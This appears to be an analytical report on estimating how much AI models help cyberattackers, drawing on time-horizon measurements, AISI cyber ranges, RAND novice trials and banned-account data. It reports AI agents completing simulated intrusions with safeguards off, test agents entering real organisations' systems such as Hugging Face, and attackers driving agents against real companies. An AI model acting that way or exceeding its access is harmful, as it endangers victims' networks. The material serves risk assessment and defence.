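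When a model succeeds at nearly everything, very different curves fit its results about equally well. One curve might fall below 80% just past 12 hours and another not for several days, and no task in the suite is long enough to tell them apart. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could reliably do 80% of all hacking tasks of that length would still have about a one-in-four chance of solving all six. Repeated attempts at the same task add little information because they usually have the same outcome. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

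The 10.5-hour horizon from Lyptus has a similar weakness. Going by the summary's ranges, the longest task in the study takes an expert 6.8 hours. The horizon must then come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, which depends on success continuing to fall at the same rate for longer tasks. The result reasonably suggests that the horizon is longer than the available tasks, but the exact number of hours means little.

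This matters most for the stronger attackers. The evidence can distinguish a 15-minute horizon from a three-hour one reasonably well, but not a 15-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, even though models with those two horizons might help an attacker in very different ways.

### Whether length measures difficulty

Longer tasks would help only if length remains a good guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 re-analysis of METR's software results is mostly about this problem. METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's on all 12 measures they used.

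The correction affected models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes most. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance in the choice of tasks and the outcomes of runs, but not for a curve of the wrong shape. AISI's error bars come from resampling its tasks and runs, so they would not account for this kind of error either.

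Peters's six minutes and AISI's 16 minutes both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which METR's software tasks were all about equally hard for AI. If hacking tasks have a similar plateau, a rise from 6 to 16 minutes is weak evidence of greater ability. But hacking tasks could equally have a plateau somewhere else, or none. Nguyen and Fithian analysed only software tasks, and they recommend rechecking the relationship between human time and AI success whenever someone extends the method to a new field. This check matters because METR found only a weak relationship when it tried the method on questions about videos.

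Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows how the relationship between task length and difficulty continues for longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to go much further. The span per person at OC3 starts at 480 hours, 16 times as long. An assessor who extends a trend in horizons to that level assumes that difficulty keeps rising with length at the same rate, which no existing task suite can test.

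AISI's results suggest that longer hacking tasks aren't always harder for models. AISI times its narrow tasks and also sorts them by the knowledge they require, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% success rate and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yet the same two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the horizon suite. The two sets of results may differ in their tasks and token limits, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if the models fail more often on tasks that need rare knowledge than on tasks that merely take a long time, an assessor should consider both the knowledge a task requires and its length before deciding what a model could do for an attacker.

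### From single tasks to whole networks

A model can be good at isolated tasks and poor at linking them into an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3 Codex was strong on bounded, well-defined tasks but completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios. Lyptus found a horizon of 3 to 10 hours for the same model, so a horizon of several hours on isolated tasks doesn't imply that a model can run an operation of that length.

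AISI tests longer attacks on its two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on an imitation company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models have improved quickly on "The Last Ones". With ten million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

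Models first completed entire simulated attacks in spring 2026, with 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's tests, a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

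The ranges are better evidence that a model can link many steps together than of how long a task it can do. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones are not enough to conclude that it has a 50% horizon of at least 20 hours. The Last Ones is one network, which may or may not happen to suit a given model, and the attempts used 40 times as many tokens as AISI allows when it measures horizons. Even on this network, 6 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

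The models also start inside an undefended network. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had gained access.

AISI tests the most capable closed models with the safeguards that block hacking requests switched off, and attackers can't normally use them that way. Open models are an important comparison because anyone can download and run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint assessment of the open model Kimi K3 that AISI and its American counterpart published in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. On narrow tasks, open models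 are only months behind. AISI found that another open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months.

### Harder networks and human defenders

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, and its machines have automated protection. AISI took five months to build the range and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

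Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make a true success rate below about 74% unlikely on this simulated network, which is much stronger evidence of reliability than any result from The Last Ones.

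GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 15.4 hours are the model's running time, not a time horizon. To estimate a time horizon, AISI would need to know how long human experts take on this range and on others of different lengths. Neither Astra model appeared to have a published cyber time horizon by early December 2026. Even an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five $168 runs, if the amateur could get the model without its safeguards.

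A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they could reach internal systems from the start without breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no security team to detect and respond to attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

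Models do seem relatively weak at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on isolated tasks was 100% for attacking networks and 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, but 52% for avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51% in the same three categories, so the newer model improved at breaking in but hardly at all at staying hidden. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC has also noted that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If this continues, horizons measured on undefended targets will increasingly overstate what a model can do against an organisation that watches its network closely, but will remain a fair guide for organisations that don't.

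Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the Zero Energy results. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error gave the models a head start at AISI. Neither result settles how well the Astra models would do against a well-protected company.

During tests in 2026, AI agents also entered the systems of real organisations, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face incident. These cases show that these abilities can transfer to real networks, but they do not establish how often agents succeed.

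## Matching horizon bands to attackers

Whether a model makes an attacker more dangerous depends on what limits the attacker. A skill-limited attacker fails because no one in the operation can do a necessary step, however much time they spend. A labour-limited attacker can do every step but lacks the skilled hours to attack more often or to attack more targets.

The same model, with the same horizon, can help two attackers in different ways. In an invented example, an extortion gang's attacks have six steps, which would take an expert 2, 6, 12, 8, 3 and 20 hours, or 51 hours in all, and a model can reliably do only the 12-hour step. If nobody in the gang can do that step, the gang has never completed an attack, and the model might let it complete its first. If the gang can already do the step, the model frees 12 of the 51 hours, so the gang can carry out about 1.3 times as many attacks (51/39).

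### The procedure

An assessor can match a model to an attacker as follows:

1. Divide the operation into steps. For each one, record how long it would take an expert and how rare that kind of expert is.
2. Mark the steps that nobody in the operation can do, and the steps that its members can do but can't staff.
3. Find the longest marked step, and check whether the model reliably completes tasks of that length and kind.
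4. Estimate what the attempts would cost, including retries and supervision, and compare this with the attacker's budget.
5. Check whether the attacker can use the model at all, and whether its safeguards would block the work.

If the model fails at any of the last three points, it doesn't remove the obstacle, though it may still save time on other steps.

The list of steps can easily grow too long. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as getting in or moving through a network. It has a useful rule for keeping the list short, which is to count a goal as a step only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. It also records whether an attacker needs every method under a goal, can try several until one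 works, or has to choose one. This affects the second point of the procedure, because an attacker who can't use one method may have another that works just as well.

Murray and colleagues keep the steps broad for OC4 and OC5 operations, since outsiders rarely know how states carry them out. The procedure is therefore least precise for the strongest attackers.

An assessor could rate the rarity of the expertise a task requires on the scale that AISI uses for its narrow tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels: people with a technical background but little security experience, apprentices with one to three years of experience, practitioners with three to ten, and experts with more than ten. A one-hour step that needs ten years of experience is a bigger obstacle to an amateur than its length suggests. For such a step, the model's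 success rate on expert-level tasks is more informative than its horizon.

A skill-limited attacker has to get past every step, so the model must be able to do all the steps the attacker can't do. The longest of these is usually the last one the model will master. A labour-limited attacker faces no such threshold, because each step the model can do frees some hours. The longest step only determines when the labour shortage ends completely.

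Planning belongs on the list too. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described models that were good at individual actions but struggled to keep to a strategy over thousands of them, remember what they had learned about a network, and change course at a dead end. Part of this assessment is now out of date, because newer models can complete whole simulated networks. Still, a novice who can't plan an attack needs the model to plan it as well as carry out each step, which makes the model's task much longer than it is for a professional, who can plan the attack and hand over one step at a time.

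Some attackers already have enough skill and labour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why states have mostly used cyber operations for tactical ends: attackers struggle to predict the effects of an operation, to work within complex secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to change these reasons to different degrees. Only the shortage of experts is clearly a shortage of skilled hours. A model with a long horizon might help predict effects, but it would do little about secrecy rules.

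### Expertise, scale and costly phases

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) is a one-page matrix that separates an upgrade in expertise from an upgrade in scale for each kind of attacker. Condensed, those two columns are:

| Attacker | What more expertise would allow | What more scale would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-technical person | Doing harm once they have access to a system | No scale upgrade; the model might suggest hacking as a way to do harm |
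| Technical non-expert | Running an attack from start to finish | The same |
| Niche expert, such as a cybercrime group | Attacking hardened targets | Personalised fraud and other cybercrime in bulk |
| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, stealthy campaign of the kind associated with states | Finding and ranking targets |
| State | Genuinely new kinds of threat | A massive increase in the number of campaigns |

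The expertise column corresponds to skill limits and the scale column to labour limits. Every attacker in the matrix could gain expertise, so even a strong attacker can be skill-limited. A state, for example, is skill-limited when it wants to do something that nobody yet knows how to do. The same attacker can also be skill-limited against a bank and labour-limited against small shops.

A third column covers attack tools that a model helps someone build for other people. This complicates the matching because the person who needs the skill may not be the one who carries out the attack. If a model lets an expert build an automated tool that is easy to use, a novice gains without ever using the model, and an assessor who considers only direct users would miss this. The matrix contains no durations or success rates, so it can help an assessor decide which kind of gain to look for, but not when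 a model is good enough to provide it.

Google DeepMind's method quantifies the labour side. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "capability uplift" from "throughput uplift". They then look for bottlenecks, the phases of an attack that cost the attacker most.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and SolarWinds, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them. The experts estimated how many working days each phase would take a colleague of median skill without AI. At least two experts considered each attack, either making separate estimates or reviewing a colleague's. The researchers converted the days to money at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least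 10% of an attack's total resources.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that salary is $250 an hour, so we can turn their averages back into hours:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost | Expert hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing the attack tools | 9 of 13 | 36% | $206,700 | 830 |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 | 180 |
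| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% | $525,000 | 2,100 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% | $19,300 | 77 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% | $15,800 | 63 |
| Controlling compromised machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 | 69 |
| Installing a lasting presence | 2 | 3% | $8,300 | 33 |

The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that they are averages over all thirteen attacks. SolarWinds distorts the third row. Without it, the share of resources spent on carrying out the final aim falls to 11%, and the cost falls to $16,500, or 66 hours. The hours are totals for a phase, not the lengths of single tasks.

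Partial automation gives a labour-limited attacker fairly modest gains until little human work remains. If a model takes over a fraction f of the hours at no cost, the attacker can run 1/(1 − f) times as many operations. Given the shares of hours, taking over all the preparation of tools would multiply operations by about 1.6, and adding the study of targets would raise that to 2.2. A tenfold increase would require the model to take over 90% of the hours, which means nearly every phase.

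The method is much less informative about skill limits. The experts imagined a competent colleague who could eventually do everything, so they expressed every obstacle as a number of days. A novice might fail to install a lasting presence, a step that took only 3% of the resources, and the survey would not show this. The assessor has to find out separately what the particular attacker can't do.

The model results in the same work are now out of date. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale. The model did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, where it solved 40% of the challenges. It solved only about 6% of the exploitation challenges. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern in Irregular's tests, where it solved exploitation but scored about half on evasion.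 The phases that take attackers the most effort may change slowly, but an assessor needs recent results to judge which of them a model can take over.

### How reliable the model has to be

Suppose an attack has n steps, and the model completes each with probability p on any one try and gets up to k tries at each. If all the tries are independent, the chance of completing the attack is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^k]^n

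In a ten-step attack with one try at each step, a model that succeeds on 80% of tries completes the attack about 11% of the time, and a model that succeeds on 50% completes it about 0.1% of the time. With three tries per step, the first model gets through each step 99.2% of the time and completes the attack about 92% of the time. The second gets through each step 87.5% of the time and completes the attack about 26% of the time. For a 90% chance of completing the attack, the first model needs three tries per step and the second needs seven.

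Retries help less if failures repeat. If a model's 80% success rate means that it always completes four-fifths of the steps it might meet and never completes the others, its chance of finishing a ten-step attack stays at 11% however often it tries. Nguyen and Fithian's results on repeated runs suggest that real models fall somewhere between this case and one where each try is independent. The all-or-nothing results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) are an extreme case, and more tries would probably not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol much.

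A failed try can also alert the defender. The table below shows how much these two problems could matter if each step has an even chance of giving the same result on every try, if each failed try has a 30% chance of ending the attack, or if both are true. These values are invented because nobody has published good estimates for either.

| Ten-step attack | 80% per try | 50% per try |
| --- | --- | --- |
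| One try per step | 11% | 0.1% |
| Three independent tries | 92% | 26% |
| Three tries, with some detection | 47% | 5% |
| Three tries, with some repeated failures | 33% | 2% |
| Three tries, with both | 23% | 0.8% |

Together, the two problems remove most of the benefit of retrying. Detection also depends on the victim. AISI's hardened range had no security team, so a failed attempt there used up only time and tokens.

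An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit can tolerate much lower reliability. With an 11% chance of success per victim, they succeed about once in nine victims, and with a 0.1% chance, about once in a thousand. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets can't make up for a low success rate by attacking other companies.

Attackers can also do some of the steps themselves. If a professional reliably handles eight of the ten steps and the model gets one try at each of the other two, the attack has a 64% chance of success if the model is 80% reliable on each step, and a 25% chance if it is 50% reliable. A model that is useless to a novice who relies on it for the whole attack can therefore be quite useful to a professional.

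The independence assumption can also be too pessimistic. Murray and colleagues point out that a method an attacker has used to move through a network may work again later. They ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply those chances. A failed attack may also leave progress that a later one can use. RAND saw one AI model use progress that a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money.

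### What the attacker can pay for and use

Most attackers can now afford a single attempt. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models. On the hardened range, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours but cost only $429, according to Help Net Security.

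Price matters more to attackers who rely on volume. A thousand attempts at $46 each would cost $46,000, well above the $10,000 ceiling for OC2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro they would cost about $1,200, but V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. Both totals would be lower in practice because many failed attempts would stop early.

Access is a more serious obstacle, because a restricted model helps only those who can use it. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has full use of the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying an open model. This is a reasonable worst case, but it can overstate what an amateur can do when only a few approved companies can use the model without safeguards.

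For attackers without special access, the best open-weight model is a better guide. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI regards the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

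If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, open models' lag of 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. An open model's horizon would then be roughly a third to a half of a closed frontier model's.

This ratio could be badly wrong after a sudden jump. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026. If the lag stayed the same, open models of that standard would have appeared between August and November. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it outperformed GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and puts the newer GLM-5.3's lag at the upper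 end of AISI's range. The two lags were measured differently, but they give no sign that the gap is still closing.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. That seems right over a year or two, but restrictions can still matter over a few months, because defenders with early access to a closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model.

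According to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), most documented criminal use of AI models so far has involved closed ones, so safeguards evidently don't stop all misuse. But the documented cases probably understate the use of open models, because companies can monitor their own services and nobody can monitor a private copy of an open model. An assessor should estimate separately what an attacker could do with the best open model and with a closed model whose safeguards are on, and use the greater of the two.

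### Provisional bands

Applying the procedure to every pair of model and attacker would take a long time, so the table below gives rough bands as a starting point. No published source proposes these bands; we inferred them from the durations in RAND's levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

The boundaries between bands are an hour, a working day, a week and a month of expert work. A model's horizon here is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. It is measured on the kind of task the attacker needs, using a model they can access and a token budget they would pay for. We chose 80% because a model with a 50% success rate usually fails a ten-step chain, even with three tries per step. If the ratio between 80% and 50% horizons on software tasks holds for hacking, this choice reduces Lyptus's 10.5-hour horizon for GPT-5.3 Codex to between 1.8 and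 2.6 hours.

| 80% horizon | Who gains most | Route | What would refute the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 hour | Criminals at OC2 and OC3 with many short, repetitive jobs | Scale | Criminals save no time on these jobs, or novices with the model complete whole attacks that defeat novices without it |
| 1–8 hours | Novices and OC1 amateurs | Expertise: the model does steps that nobody in the operation can do | In a randomised trial, novices with the model succeed no more often than novices without it |
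| 8–40 hours | OC2 professionals | Scale: the model does day-long to week-long jobs against several victims at once | Professionals with the model attack no more victims per month of their own work |
| 40–160 hours | Small criminal groups between OC2 and OC3 | Expertise: the model does long specialist jobs, such as building a custom tool | Groups with the model still have to hire specialists or buy their tools, and can't attack better-defended victims |
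| Over 160 hours | OC3 syndicates and OC4 states | Scale: more long operations at once; for syndicates, also work that would otherwise need a state's experts | Agencies and syndicates with the model run no more long operations than before, and syndicates attempt nothing new |

An attacker who gains from one band continues to gain in higher bands. The table shows the band at which each kind of attacker's main obstacle would probably stop holding them back.

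The 8-hour boundary comes from the working time of an OC1 amateur, which may be equal to only 5 to 8 expert hours. A model near the top of the second band could therefore carry out an entire amateur-sized attack as a single task. A model with a shorter horizon would still help an amateur who was stuck on one two-hour step.

At OC2, a person is already broadly capable and spends 120 to 200 hours on an operation. We expect such a person to delegate jobs that take a day or a week and use the time saved on other victims. The 160-hour boundary falls within the 120-to-200-hour range, so a model in the fourth band could do close to a professional's entire operation as one task. For a small group, having such a model would be like adding a specialist.

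The top band is very wide. OC3's span per person starts at 480 hours and OC4's is 2,000, so a model with a 200-hour horizon would fall well short of the longest jobs a member of either operation might do. An article in Just Security describes a more demanding standard, under which a fully autonomous system must carry out operations that now require tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. Each of those hackers would work about as long as a member of an OC3 operation, though a system that divided the work well could meet the standard with a shorter horizon.

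The refuting observations count only if the attackers have had the model long enough to learn to use it. A year without more attacks would prove little if only approved companies had access, or if defenders had improved equally fast. Researchers can test the first two bands with volunteers in weeks. For the top two, they will mostly have to rely on incident records, where the number of attackers and the model they used are often unknown.

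Current tests also limit how precisely an assessor can place a model. We put everything under an hour in one band because difficulty plateaus among METR's short software tasks. A model that solves everything in AISI's suite has probably reached the 8–40 hour band but could belong in a higher one.

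## Checking the lower bands against evidence on novices

If the provisional bands are right, a model with an 80% horizon of one to eight hours should let people with little hacking skill do things they couldn't do before. RAND's randomised trial for AISI is the most direct test of what AI does for such people. Less than a month after publishing it, RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved all of the same challenges, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved.

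### RAND's trial with chatbots

The 157 participants in RAND's trial attempted security challenges, including three complete attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The half with AI access used chatbots from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

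| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion of the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of this size. Splitting 157 participants by both skill and AI access leaves few people in each group. Suppose that 48% of 39 novices with AI and 30% of 39 novices without it completed the easiest chain. (These figures are invented, apart from the 18-point difference.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance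 of detecting a true difference of 18 points.

So the trial doesn't show that chatbots were useless to novices. It also doesn't establish that novices gained more than technical participants, because the 13-point gap between the two groups' estimated gains comes from two uncertain estimates.

The results on the harder chains are more informative. If chatbots had enabled a large share of novices to complete them, even a trial this small would have shown it. The participants had eight hours, and technical participants with AI struggled too.

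Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. This makes sense because beginners face complicated tools and opaque procedures before they can attempt anything (Schachner and Wachter, 2026, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity*). But help that runs out after the first few steps increases the number of people who start an attack, not necessarily the number who finish one.

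The speed figures are hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the 2.2 figure would understate the benefit.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found a clearer effect. Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight hacking tasks, broken into small steps, and recorded 101 attempts. Participants with code written by mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found an advantage, but it was not statistically significant.

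Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained more. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that could be regression to the mean if the researchers identified weak performers by their results without AI, because people who do badly once often do better the next time without help.

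Results from a hacking competition fit the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Because the competition wasn't a randomized trial, the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

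The trial tested models that almost certainly belong in the lowest horizon band. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, and Anthropic released that model shortly after the newest ones in the trial. For horizons under an hour, the bands predict that criminals with many short jobs will save time but novices will gain no new abilities. The near-universal failure on the harder chains is consistent with that prediction. The 18-point difference on the easiest chain may mean that novices start to benefit sooner, at least on simple attacks.

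### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, RAND reported giving the same challenges to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model carry out computing tasks by itself. The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

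RAND changed the model, the tool and the role of the human together, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered. A rough calculation suggests that the model accounts for only part of the difference. About six months separate the trial's newest chatbots from Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, they grew about 2.4-fold in that time. With success curves as steep as those METR found for software, the odds of success on a typical task would roughly double, raising a 5% chance to about 10%. Improvement at the trend rate therefore wouldn't turn almost universal failure into complete success, although individual models can do much better than the trend.

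The tool probably made a large difference. A chatbot user has to carry out each suggestion, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately, whereas an agent runs the commands and reads the results itself. Even the choice of agent tool can matter a great deal. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a set of security tests, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 59.3% with Claude Code and 42% with another tool.

Removing the human may have helped as well. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that many people with less expertise in a live contest resorted to "answer shopping", repeatedly asking the AI for a solution in the hope that one would work. Some people with little or no experience did use the AI to learn missing concepts, and then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have approached. A trial that averages the results of both groups measures how well people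 use the model as well as what the model can do.

RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without expertise. That is plausible, but the follow-up included no novices and no comparison group. The users were researchers who knew that each challenge had a solution and could tell when a process had frozen. A beginner might give up during installation, stop the agent too early, or fail to notice that it had succeeded. RAND acknowledges that installing and running the tool may intimidate some non-technical users, although chatbots can increasingly help with that.

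A better test would randomly assign novices to an agent, a chatbot or a search engine, and record how long each challenge takes an expert. Without those times, RAND's challenges can't be assigned to a horizon band with any confidence.

In at least one real case, a beginner succeeded with agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He often gave vague instructions and left the agent to work out the rest. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory exercise would be that a novice can use an agent against real companies. But it is one case, and it came to light because the attacker's records were found. Nobody knows how many beginners tried the same thing and failed.

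### Accounts banned for misuse

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers many more attackers, drawing on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

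Before AI, a wide range of techniques was a sign of skill, so the small difference suggests that the model is supplying methods the weaker users didn't know. The figures fit the idea that AI removes skill limits, but they are weak evidence for it.

There is no record of how many techniques the least skilled people would have used without AI, so the comparison doesn't measure uplift. The count measures the range of things people used Claude for, and someone can try 16 techniques without completing an attack. If Claude mistakenly put some skilled people in the unskilled group and some unskilled people in the skilled one, those errors would narrow the difference between the two averages.

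Selection could have the same effect. The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, chosen because they contained enough detail for a thorough analysis. A novice who asked for help with three things and gave up might not have left enough detail, in which case the remaining novices would be unusually active. The most skilled attackers are probably better at disguising their purpose, and they can run an open model on their own machines, where Anthropic can't see them. The data may therefore leave out many of the weakest and strongest users, and the gap in range between them could be much larger than 16 against 20.

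*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the analysis, reports that two-thirds of the accounts (560) used the model to write malicious software, but only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of the activity was therefore preparation. Completing an attack usually depends on what happens after the break-in, so the accounts are a poor test of whether a novice can do it.

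The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled people using models for live operations. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The risk rating also combines a user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution, and actual or potential harm, and they note that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

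Of the 832 accounts, 80% had used Claude Code, so most of the attackers Anthropic could analyse were already using an agent by the time RAND published its results on chatbots. RAND's follow-up therefore probably resembles real misuse more closely than its trial does.

### What a novice still lacks

A novice with a capable agent still has to decide whom to attack, and in late 2025 agents were weak at such open-ended work. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on ten laboratory challenges when they had a specific task, but less well when the instructions were looser and more realistic. It also compares an agent with a human analyst on a real incident. According to SC Media, the agent found nothing in an hour, while the analyst found a way in and gained full access in about five minutes.

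Newer agents need less direction. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that in autumn 2026, one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, on instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The model use cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per site tried. At that price an attacker can find weak targets by trying sites indiscriminately, but those targets may not be valuable. One victim said that the compromised site held only product support information.

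Staying hidden is difficult for a novice, who has to avoid the victim's security team, the AI company and the police. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that agents still do relatively badly at avoiding detection. Using a closed model also gives the AI company a record of everything the novice asked for.

Most criminals seem to want help with concealment. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts had used AI to evade defences, often by disguising malicious software. Disguising malware can fool a security product, but it doesn't hide the person running the attack. The man who breached 14 companies left more than 1,000 agent sessions for researchers to recover, and *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes "gaping holes" in his work. A novice may not know which traces are dangerous and so may never ask the model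 to remove them.

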